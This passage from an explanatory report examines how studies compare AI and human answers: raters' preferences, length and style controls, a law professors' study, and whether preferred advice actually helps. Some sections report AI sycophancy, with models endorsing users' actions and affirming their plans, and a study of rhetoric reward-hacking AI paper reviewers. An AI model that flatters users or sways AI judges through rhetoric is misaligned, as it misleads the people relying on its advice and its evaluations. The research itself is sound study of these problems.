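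Those evaluators were physicians, and doctors may judge warmth differently from patients. In the cancer study, the two groups disagreed strongly. The table shows the share of answers that each group rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy:

| Questions and rater | Physicians' answers | GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Education, rated by oncologists | 6.4% | 76.2% |
| Education, rated by patients | 61.6% | 56.8% |
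| Treatment, rated by oncologists | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Treatment, rated by patients | 70.3% | 16.9% |

Oncologists thought GPT-4 was more empathic on both kinds of question, while patients thought the physicians were, especially on treatment. The patients all had cancer and had exchanged messages with oncologists before. They may have seen a clear recommendation as a sign of care and given less weight to sympathetic phrases. They may also have given GPT-4's treatment answers low marks for empathy because they didn't trust those answers.

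In the comparison of answers about sleep, though, lay people found ChatGPT's more helpful, while professionals preferred the specialists' answers.

Emotional support may depend on personal experience as well as tone. Patients helped answer 20 of the questions in the IBD book, contributing mainly on psychological issues. ChatGPT did worse than the book on these 20 questions (*p* = 0.006), although the two did about equally well overall. Someone who has lived with the disease can describe what helped them, which a model can't honestly do. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that patients' experience made the difference.

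Warmth can matter even in subjects like mathematics. Raters in the mathematics study thought the human answers showed empathy because the writers recognized why a student might be confused and chose examples to match.

### Why subject is hard to isolate

Each explanation fits some of the results, but none accounts for the whole table, partly because other differences between the studies could matter as much as the subject. For example, the Reddit and IBD studies both compared GPT-3.5 with doctors, but ChatGPT's win rate was 30 points lower in the IBD study. The IBD questions covered a different area of medicine, but the human answers were also much more polished, the text was in Chinese rather than English, and half of the evaluators were patients.

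The choice of model alone can have a large effect on results. In the autism study, ChatGPT and ERNIE Bot answered the same questions, and the same evaluators compared both with the same physicians' answers. Counting only choices between each model and the physicians gives win rates of 43% for ChatGPT and 28% for ERNIE Bot. If one study had tested ChatGPT on autism and another ERNIE Bot on asthma, readers might have attributed this 15-point gap to the subject.

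GDPval shows an even larger effect over time, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 differing by more than 70 points. A study of law from 2024 and a study of medicine from 2026 could therefore give very different results even if models were equally good at both subjects in any given year.

To isolate the effect of subject, researchers would need to test the same model across several subjects, against human responders of similar skill who had similar time to write. The raters would also need to know each subject equally well. GDPval comes fairly close, because it uses experienced professionals and the same procedure for every occupation. But its 220 graded tasks include only five per occupation, so one unusual task could change an occupation's result by 20 percentage points. The occupations also use different kinds of files. Claude did better on slide decks and spreadsheets while GPT-5 did better on plain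 text, so an apparent difference between two occupations could reflect how well a model makes slides.

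## Making the comparison fair: writing style and human effort

A model's answer can win because of its style, or because the human responder had only a few minutes to write. Researchers can try to remove the effect of style by matching the answers' lengths, adjusting the results statistically or rewriting the answers. They can't calculate what a hurried person would have written with more time, so they have to address time pressure when they collect the human answers.

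### Length matching

Length matching means making the two answers about equally long before raters see them. The simplest way is to give the model a word limit based on the human answers. Researchers can also ask the human writers to write more, or keep only the pairs that are similar in length.

Each way of matching answer length has a drawback. A word limit may force the model to leave out something useful, and a minimum length may lead people to pad their answers. Keeping only pairs of similar length can change the mix of questions. For example, if a housing adviser writes 150-word answers only about complicated disputes, most of the matched pairs will be about complicated disputes.

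Matching the average length of the model and human answers isn't enough to make the comparison fair. Suppose half of the human answers have 30 words, the other half have 150, and all the model's answers have 90. The averages are equal, but the model's answer is three times as long in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. If raters mainly dislike answers that are too short, the model gains more in the first half than it loses in the second.

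### Style control

Style control leaves the answers alone and adjusts the win rate afterwards. In a simple version, researchers calculate a normalized length difference for each pair:

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This is 0 when the answers are equally long and approaches 1 when A is much longer. Fifty extra words count for more when the answers are short: 100 words against 50 gives 0.33, while 550 against 500 gives 0.05. Researchers then add the difference to the Bradley-Terry model:

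ln(odds that A beats B) = ln a − ln b + γd

Software estimates the strengths *a* and *b* together with γ (gamma), which measures how strongly raters' choices follow length. Setting d to 0 gives the formula's predicted win rate for answers of equal length.

For example, suppose that in half of a study's pairs the two answers are equally long, and the model wins 60% of them. In the other half, the model's answer is three times as long (d = 0.5), and the model wins 80%. The raw win rate is 70%. In log-odds, 60% is 0.41 and 80% is 1.39, so γ is (1.39 − 0.41) / 0.5, or 1.96. The style-controlled win rate is 60%. Researchers can add terms for headings, lists or other features in the same way.

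The 60% is a reliable estimate because half of the pairs were equally long. In the comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on Reddit, ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, which gives a d of about 0.6. Few physicians wrote as much as ChatGPT did, so a style-controlled win rate for that study would rely on extrapolating from pairs of unequal length.

### When extra words carry extra content

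Adjusting for length can remove a real advantage, because the formula includes only the number of words. If a longer answer wins because it tells the tenant the deadline for making a claim, the formula treats those extra words the same as repetition.

In the example above, style control lowered the model's win rate from 70% to 60%. The 70% figure is the better measure of the model's helpfulness if the longer answers won because they contained more useful information, and the 60% figure is better if the extra words added nothing. The same choices would produce the same γ in both cases, so someone has to read the answers to tell which case applies.

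An adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of style. Two answers of equal length can differ in warmth, fluency or confidence, and the effect of any feature that researchers don't measure stays in the adjusted win rate, where it looks like a difference in content.

### Rewriting an answer in another style

Researchers can rewrite the human answers in the model's style, trying to keep the content the same, and ask raters to compare the pairs again. If the human answers then win half the time, style probably explained the model's lead. In the Harvard study of peer reviews, Claude kept its lead after the researchers did this.

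*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested how rhetoric affects AI reviewers' scores for research papers by having Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the papers. In one set of results, the average score rose from 6.29 to 6.67 when the rewrite played up a paper's novelty, and fell to 5.91 when it played the novelty down. Rewrites that presented the evidence more favorably raised the same average to 6.96, but barely changed another average (5.20 before and 5.16 after).

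It is hard to rewrite an answer without adding content. This was a problem in the second study by Kumar and colleagues. Their first study found that raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 above popular Reddit comments on self-discipline, and they wanted to know whether the models' lead came mainly from style or from content that an editor could add to a human comment.

They took 25 of the posts, each with its top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply, and had GPT-5 write two edited versions of both. For one version, GPT-5 looked for gaps in the advice and filled them, and for the other, it followed suggestions from raters in the first study. Forty-nine new raters then each ranked the four edited replies to each of two posts.

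| Reply | Average words | Rank, best overall | Rank, long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, unedited | 113 | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| GPT-4o reply, unedited | 191 | Not ranked | Not ranked |
| Reddit comment, gaps filled | 317 | 1 | 3 |
| Reddit comment, raters' suggestions | 120 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o reply, gaps filled | Not reported | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o reply, raters' suggestions | Not reported | 3 | 2 |

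Filling the gaps made the Reddit comments competitive with GPT-4o's edited replies, but it also nearly tripled their length. GPT-5 had instructions to make minimal edits and keep the length similar to the original, but also to add the most important missing elements from a list of seven, which included practical steps, ways around obstacles and a way to track progress. Adding these elements in only a few extra words would be difficult.

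In one published example, a 22-word comment advised someone who felt lost at 31 to become a fitness instructor. GPT-5's version, at about 155 words, suggested searching for gyms that were hiring, taking a cheap one-day first-aid course and running a free workout in a park, and it ended with a crisis hotline. A rater could prefer this version for its practical steps or because it looked more thorough. The study shows that a model can improve how raters judge a human comment, but not whether the improvement comes from style or content.

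The Reddit comments that stayed close to their original length came last in both rankings. This is consistent with raters preferring longer answers, but GPT-5 had also added less advice to these comments, because its instructions ruled out recommendations that raters hadn't asked for.

The exact order is also uncertain, because with about 98 rankings, a version that raters placed at random could easily outrank the others anywhere from 43% to 57% of the time. The new raters never saw the unedited comments, so any estimate of how much the editing helped depends on ratings from different people in the first study.

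### The law professors' study

Nyarko and colleagues, who found that law professors preferred models' answers to those written by their peers, used both a length target and a statistical check on style. They invited all 60 professors who had taught contract law from a particular casebook in the previous four years, and 16 of them, from 14 American law schools, took part.

Each professor first wrote eight questions like those first-year students ask after class, with a sample answer to each. The researchers selected 40 questions, ten each on cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical situations, and policy. In one hypothetical, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then shouts "I revoke!" when the swimmers are halfway there. The student asks whether the winner can still claim the prize.

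Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Under the instructions, they had about three minutes per answer and were to avoid research and long reflection. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM largely relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro but could also draw on the casebook.

Finally, the professors compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and never judged their own. They chose the answer they would rather give to a student, considering clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching. They could also flag either or both answers as harmful to student learning. They made 2,918 forced choices, some of them between answers from the two models.

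| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors, average | Professors, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, models against professors | 75.92% | 74.75% | 24.67% | 2.96–51.15% |
| Harm rate | 3.41% | 3.64% | 12.06% | 1.00–39.75% |

Together, the models had a win rate of 75.33% and a harm rate of 3.53%. All sixteen professors chose the models' answers more often than their colleagues', and the lowest rate for any professor was 56%. The models' lead was similar across the four kinds of question. Gemini's win rate, for example, ranged from 74.24% on hypotheticals to 77.17% on cases and statutes.

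The harm rate is the share of professors who flagged an answer, averaged over all answers from that source. An answer counts as harmful if it would mislead students or hinder their learning. Leaving out the professor with the highest rate would lower the human average only to about 10%, so one person doesn't explain the gap. However, flagging was optional, and in a trial run a comparison took about 45 seconds. A low harm rate therefore means few professors noticed serious problems, and they may have missed some.

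### How much style explains

Nyarko and colleagues based the models' length target on the professors' sample answers. They told the models to write 50 to 108 words (the range of the middle half of the samples), ideally about 90 (the average), and to go up to 155 (the longest) only if the question needed it. They also told the models not to use bullet points or filler, or to sound as if they had done research.

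Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes this as calibrating the models' answers to "match the length and structure of human answers". But the professors judged answers from the next stage, not the sample answers. At that stage, each professor was replying to someone else's questions and may have had less to write. The paper doesn't report the length of the judged answers, either the professors' or the models'. A quarter of the sample answers were shorter than 50 words, the models' minimum. If a similar share of the professors' later answers were that short, many pairs differed in length even if the averages matched.

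Nyarko and colleagues also measured seven features of each answer and estimated how well those features predicted the professors' choices. The table converts their results into win rates, showing how often an answer would win if it scored one standard deviation higher than its rival on one feature and the same on the other six.

| Feature | Implied win rate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
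| Length | 65% | Yes |
| Confident tone | 51% | No |
| Nuance in reasoning | 50% | No |
| Structure | 50% | No |
| Legal references | 49% | No |
| Clarity | 43% | Yes |
| Teaching support | 41% | Yes |

The researchers measured clarity with the Flesch reading-ease score, which depends only on the length of words and sentences. Accurate legal terms can lower that score, so the low figure for clarity doesn't mean that professors disliked clear answers. The measure of teaching support is also crude, because it is based partly on how many question marks an answer contained.

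The researchers then used the seven features to predict how often each model should win. Both models won more often than predicted, and the gap was largest where their predicted chance of winning was lowest. The researchers concluded that style explained only part of the models' lead. They show the comparison in a graph but don't report a style-controlled win rate to compare with the 75.33%.

Their method differs from style control because the formula has no term for who wrote the answer. If the models' answers were both longer and better, the formula attributes some of the improvement from quality to length. This makes the test demanding, and the seven features still couldn't explain the models' whole lead. But some of the remainder could be due to warmth or fluency, which the features didn't include.

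By a rough estimate, the models' answers would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the professors' for length alone to explain a 75% win rate, if the judged answers varied in length as much as the sample answers did. If the models wrote 90 words, the professors would have averaged about 33. That seems unlikely, because the professors averaged 90 in the first stage, when the researchers also asked them to be quick. A smaller gap would be enough if the judged answers varied less in length.

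### Agreement among the professors

Nyarko and colleagues also argue that the professors' choices reflect a shared professional standard as well as a general liking for the models' answers. When two professors compared the same pair of answers, one from Gemini and one from a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. These rates were usually higher than the minimum possible given Gemini's win rate.

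This comparison is weak evidence because the measured agreement cannot fall below the minimum given by the formula. Suppose four professors judge a pair of answers and split two against two. The formula gives a minimum of zero, but two of the six pairs of professors agree, so the measured agreement is one third. Both figures would be the same if the professors had reached that split by tossing coins.

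A better benchmark is how often two professors would agree if each independently chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time. They would agree in 0.76² + 0.24² of cases, or about 63%. Professors agreed much more often than this on policy questions, but only slightly more often on the other kinds of question.

Another result better supports a shared standard. Professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's when other professors had also favored that answer. The researchers also checked whether professors who wrote better answers were harder to impress. They found no clear trend, but sixteen people are too few to rule one out.

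### Who took part, and how long they had

The participants were more likely than the invited professors as a whole to teach at one of the country's fourteen top-ranked law schools (38% against 22%) and to have tenure (94% against 83%). These differences don't suggest an especially weak human baseline. But professors who agree to a study of AI may be unusually open to AI or unusually interested in showing its faults.

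The professors also seem to be coauthors of the paper, which lists sixteen professors from fourteen law schools besides the research team. They knew the study compared models with people, but not who had written each answer.

The time limit may matter more than who took part. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs more than two minutes to type 90 words, which leaves less than a minute to think and no time to revise. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, works through a question before writing its answer.

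Later in the study, a model judge, Llama-4 Maverick, ranked more models and rated Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly higher when Gemini could reason before answering. The study therefore let its main model do a kind of preparation that it discouraged the professors from doing.

For 14 of their 153 answers, professors said they didn't teach the topic or had needed to do research. Leaving these answers out barely changed the win rates, so unfamiliar topics don't explain the models' lead. But this check doesn't show what the professors would have written with more time.

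In the later ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every model ranked above the professors. This suggests that the result holds for newer models, at least when a model does the judging. The model used as the judge had matched the professors' majority choices about as well as the best-matching professor had. The ranking still used the answers that professors had written in about three minutes.

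### What a human baseline should specify

Many researchers don't report who wrote the human answers or under what conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that ask models about images and documents. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, says reports should state at least how much time people had and what resources they could use. It also notes that people, like models, may need enough time, suitable tools and good incentives to do their best. Without these, the human baseline may be artificially low.

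**Selection and expertise.** *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a comparison between models and people in general, but a tenant seeking advice would want to know how a model compares with a housing adviser. For *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models plan and interpret experiments, researchers recruited 24 people with experience directly related to their tasks.

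**Time and pay.** *TasteVal* paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the task. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological abilities, allowed up to five hours per challenge and paid people on completion, however long they took. This can encourage people to rush, although the researchers reviewed the work at each stage before letting participants continue. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests rewarding people for doing well.

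*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people and models the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Researchers also have to decide whether people may use AI. *ABC-Bench* told participants not to use it, and asked those hired through the freelance platform Upwork to record their screens. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) let people use Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and compared them with an AI agent that used the same model. The agent scored below the better of two human attempts on most tasks. This comparison measures what people add to a model, so it can't show how they would do alone.

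In King and Worthington's peer-review study, Dolan reports, Claude wrote one set of reviews from the same instructions as the human reviewers and without external tools. For another set, it had a custom prompt and internet access, and searched an average of 12.4 times per review. Comparing the two sets can show how much the model's lead depends on the extra help.

**Average or best responder.** The models won about 75% of comparisons with the law professors as a group, but only about 49% of those with the most successful professor. The first figure is more relevant to a student assigned a professor at random, and the second to someone who wants to know whether models have surpassed the best teachers. The second may slightly overstate the best professor's ability, because the top score among sixteen people usually includes some luck.

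*TasteVal* used a stricter baseline. At least two experts attempted each task, and the researchers compared models with the best attempt. Under this rule, a model's win rate depends heavily on the number of human attempts. Suppose the model has a Bradley-Terry strength of 3 and each person has a strength of 1, so the model beats any one person 75% of the time. If raters choose the best answer from the model and two people, the usual extension of the formula gives the model a win rate of 3 / (3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. With five people of the same strength, its win rate falls to 37.5%.

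### Whether hurried answers are a fair comparison

One defense of the three-minute limit is that people may receive hurried answers in practice. *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, a commentary on the study, describes the human answers as "intentionally realistic". The researchers suggested that the professors write their sample answers as if they had a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to.

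This is a good argument if a law school is deciding whether to offer students a model for quick questions. The alternative may be a hurried reply after class, an occasional email or a classmate's guess, because no professor has time to write a careful answer. Similarly, a tenant who can't get an appointment with a housing adviser isn't helped much by the better answer the adviser would have written in an hour.

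But a realistic comparison also has to include the advantages people normally have. In office hours, a professor can speak instead of typing, ask what the student has misunderstood and refer to last week's class. The study tested single written answers and excluded references to particular lectures, so the professors worked under realistic time pressure but without these advantages. Similarly, a housing adviser with only three minutes might use one of them to read the tenant's contract.

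The argument also supports only a claim about the service people receive. To test whether a model explains contract law better than professors *can*, researchers would need to give the professors time to think, check and revise. The Harvard peer-review study came closer to those conditions. Its well-paid human reviewers read each manuscript from start to finish, yet Claude's reviews still won nearly every comparison. Models can therefore win even when the human reviewers aren't rushed, at least when another model is the judge. But that study used a newer model and a different task, so it doesn't show how much the time limit hurt the law professors.

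Researchers could measure the effect of time pressure by randomly giving the same professors three minutes for some questions and thirty for others. If the professors' win rate rose from 25% to 45% with the longer limit, the short limit would explain much of the models' lead. If it rose only to 28%, the short limit would explain little of it.

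## Whether the preferred answer does more good

Human responders might win more comparisons if they had more time, but a win rate still wouldn't show which answers do more good. Raters can prefer an answer about recovering a rental deposit that leaves the tenant no better off. To find out which of two such answers helps more, researchers could give each one to a different group of tenants and compare how many get their deposits back.

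Such a trial needs far more people than a rating study. If 50% of tenants recovered their deposit after reading one answer and 55% after reading the other, researchers would need about 2,100 tenants per answer for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a rating study, by Lee's rule of thumb, 42 independent choices are enough to detect a win rate of 75%.

### When preference is a good guide

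An answer does good if it improves what the asker knows, decides or does. Preference is a reasonable measure of this when the asker can see the benefit directly. Someone who wants a politer version of an email can read two drafts and tell which to send. An expert's preference can also be a good guide if the expert has time to check the answers and the main risk is a factual error.

Preference is a less reliable guide to benefit when the effects of advice take months to appear, or when the most useful advice is unwelcome. A tenant won't enjoy learning that they have no case, but it could save them a court fee. Kumar and colleagues asked raters to predict long-term benefit, but predictions don't show what happens to the asker. The law professors' study didn't measure whether students learned from the answers.

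Patients and experts can agree on which system is better but disagree about which conversations were good. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of instructing the same Google model. Some of the 802 participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one that guided them through preparing for a doctor's visit. Among surveyed patients, 73.8% felt prepared after using the guided version, compared with 57.0% for the basic one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of guided conversations and 50.6% of basic ones.

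For individual conversations, though, patients' and clinicians' ratings weren't significantly correlated. The researchers tested whether any correlation was stronger than 0.30, so a weaker one is possible. Still, a patient feeling prepared was not a reliable sign that a clinician would approve of the preparation.

### Better ratings but similar donations

In an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues, people rated a model's advice much more highly than another person's but made similar decisions (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, November 2026). The researchers asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some people first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another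 participant, and some decided without advice. The 572 participants included the human advisers, so about 423 people made a donation decision.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.8 | £28.3 | £30.4 |
| 95% interval | £21.9–29.7 | £24.5–32.2 | £26.2–34.5 |
| Rating of advice quality | 3.72 | 2.63 | |
| Adviser's words per conversation | 525 | 64.5 | |
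| Minutes per conversation | 4.1 | 5.2 | |

Quality ratings from people advised by ChatGPT were 0.89 standard deviations higher than those from people advised by a human. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 74% of the time. That is close to the models' win rate against the law professors, although nobody in this experiment compared two advisers.

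None of the differences in donations was statistically significant, but a moderate effect is still possible. By a rough calculation, ChatGPT could have lowered the average donation by about £10 or raised it by £1, compared with no advice.

Donations may have been similar because ChatGPT and the human advisers recommended similar amounts. ChatGPT suggested an amount in 64% of conversations and human advisers did in 33%, but the average suggestions were close, at £36.7 and £35.9 respectively. ChatGPT also gave more facts about the charity and explained its recommendation more often. People could reasonably rate ChatGPT's advice more highly for this, even if it led them to the same decision.

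The ratings weren't blind. Maier and colleagues truthfully told participants which kind of adviser they had, so people's expectations of ChatGPT could have affected their ratings. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed what they were told, but excluding the others barely changed the results. The length of ChatGPT's messages could also have affected the ratings, since it wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers. Those advisers were ordinary participants, not experts on charity.

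The experiment tested whether better-rated advice had more influence, not whether it did more good. A donation has no correct amount, and someone who gave less after realizing they needed the money for rent may have received excellent advice.

### Following advice without lasting gains

People can also follow a model's advice without feeling better for it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss their health, career or relationships, and the rest to discuss their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

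Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, by 0.09 points on a score that combined several questionnaires. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better.

The advice may still have been useful, since good advice about a sore knee or a job application might not change a general measure of well-being within three weeks. Every participant talked to the model, so the study can't show whether a human adviser, or no conversation at all, would have been better.

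Luettgau and colleagues' results also suggest that some qualities associated with high helpfulness ratings have little to do with whether people act on advice. Instructing GPT-4o to give actionable advice made it offer slightly more suggestions but didn't measurably increase the share of people who followed them. GPT-4o's messages were about equally long for people who followed its advice and people who didn't. How concrete people rated the advice didn't predict whether they followed it either, although that analysis accounted for their intention to follow it, which concreteness might have influenced.

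Tailoring the advice had a small effect. When GPT-4o had personal information about the participant, the share who followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher than with untailored advice, but no higher than in the hobby group.

In an experiment described in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when it came with bad reasons. They may still adopt bad advice that comes with a plausible explanation.

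### When people prefer to hear that they are right

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the person who asked, at the expense of sound advice. It can make an answer more appealing but less useful. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

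The human answers in that comparison came largely from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative, as Maier and colleagues point out. But their donation experiment used ordinary participants as advisers and found a similar difference. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. These figures include implicit affirmation, such as building on a plan without questioning it, and ChatGPT wrote more, so it had many more chances to affirm a plan.

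Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments on the effects of sycophancy. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of chat with a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic replies, on seven-point scales.

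| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behavior. Neither a friendly style nor a label saying a person had written the reply significantly changed these effects.

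People also preferred the replies that agreed with them. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants in the live chat rated the sycophantic model's answers 0.46 points higher for quality (interval 0.27 to 0.66). They trusted that model more and said they were more likely to use it again. The published interval implies that a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic model would give a higher quality rating than a randomly chosen user of the other model roughly 59% of the time. Participants who imagined a conflict rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality on average. Asking outside raters to imagine that the question is their own may therefore reproduce the bias.

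The experiments don't show how sycophantic advice compares with neutral advice. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference could come from the critical version making people doubt themselves. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologize. The imagined conflicts provide better evidence of harm because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The researchers still measured intentions rather than actual apologies, though.

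People reward agreement from human advisers too. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who thought their adviser had agreed with them more also tended to rate the advice as better, with a correlation of 0.32 for human advisers and 0.25 for ChatGPT. Both correlations are fairly weak, and an adviser can agree with someone because the person's plan is good. But if models agree more often, even a weak preference for agreement would raise their ratings.

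### Deciding whether to see a doctor

Medical decisions can have a correct answer, which makes it easier to tell whether advice helped. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 experiment with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each person read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms, written by patients who were deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the problem at home. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again.

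| Source of advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

ChatGPT's advice didn't improve people's decisions, and based on the published statistics, any gain was probably no more than about 4 percentage points. The improvement with Ada shows that people could make better decisions after reading advice. In separate interviews with 24 people who used one of the two systems, some criticized generic responses, and some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information.

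The trial didn't include a human adviser or measure which advice people preferred, so it can't show whether the more appealing answers led to worse decisions. Participants read a saved answer from ChatGPT and couldn't ask it questions. The model is now old, but better models may have the same problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and was too urgent in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care.

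*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more favorable result from a randomized trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. These patients rated the ease of communication during the visit at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for patients who hadn't used it. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. But they rated the visit as well as the chatbot, which is closer to measuring a real benefit than asking whether the chatbot's answers seemed helpful.

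### Liking and learning

A large trial in universities found that AI can help students learn without making them more satisfied with a course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes from spring 2025 to spring 2026, randomly assigning classes to start using AI tools immediately or a term later. The tools, which instructors designed for their own classes, included tutors, practice exercises and simulated clients for students to interview. Students took exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision.

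The tools raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Satisfaction in course evaluations changed by −0.11 standard deviations (interval −0.31 to 0.10), which isn't statistically significant. A university that relied on those evaluations would have missed the improvement in learning.

When asked about the tools directly, 16 times as many students said the tools had improved their experience as said they had made it worse. However, only 41% of students in the classes that used AI answered the survey, and those who liked the tools may have been more likely to respond. Course evaluations cover much more than AI, so students could have liked the tools without this showing in their evaluations.

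The trial tested AI as an addition to human teaching, so it doesn't show that a model teaches better than a person. In *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome*, Qin and Yu (2025) compared the two more directly by randomly assigning students to a human teacher, an online course with a chatbot, or an AI agent that lectured and answered questions. Students with the AI agent felt more in control of their learning and finished faster. Students who felt more in control also tended to score higher on the test, so a positive experience can go together with learning.

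The design of the tools may explain why Li and colleagues found a benefit, whereas some earlier trials found that generic chatbots harmed learning. Most of their instructors required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. If raters compared a hint with a complete solution, many might rate the solution as more helpful, even if a student would learn more from the hint.

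### What a single answer leaves out

Sometimes the most useful reply is a question. The tenant hasn't said which country they live in or why the landlord kept the money, and the right advice may depend on both, so a housing adviser might start by asking. In a pairwise rating, that reply could easily lose to a page of general advice, because an outside rater can't answer the adviser's questions and see the advice that would follow.

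*CARE-Bench* similarly suggests that when someone describes symptoms vaguely, the best reply may be a few targeted questions with a brief safety warning, rather than a long answer that tries to cover every possibility. People can appreciate being asked such questions when they experience the whole conversation. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary model with a version that asked for context first. They found the second version more helpful and more efficient at answering their health questions, even though it could take several turns to answer.

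A model's advice in a conversation can also differ from its answer to a single question. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly how to divide the £97, it gave the full amount to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations, it suggested giving an average of £36.7. It may have taken people's circumstances into account or adjusted its advice to what they wanted to hear. In either case, ratings of its single answers would have been a poor guide to the advice people received.

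Follow-up messages give people a chance to correct mistakes. If the tenant tries to claim a penalty and the landlord replies that no such law exists, the tenant can ask the adviser again. A careful adviser would check the law and withdraw the claim, but a sycophantic one might insist that the tenant was right. Patients already use models over longer periods. *More than Decision Support* (2026) describes people who used them to compare surgical options before treatment and to decide afterwards whether they needed another appointment.

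Comparing whole conversations is harder than comparing answers, because each person asks different questions and receives different replies. A rater might prefer one conversation only because the asker explained the problem better. Randomly assigning askers to a model or a human adviser, as Maier and colleagues did, avoids this problem. Researchers can then compare what the two groups learn, decide or do, but each asker has tried only one adviser and can't say which was more helpful.
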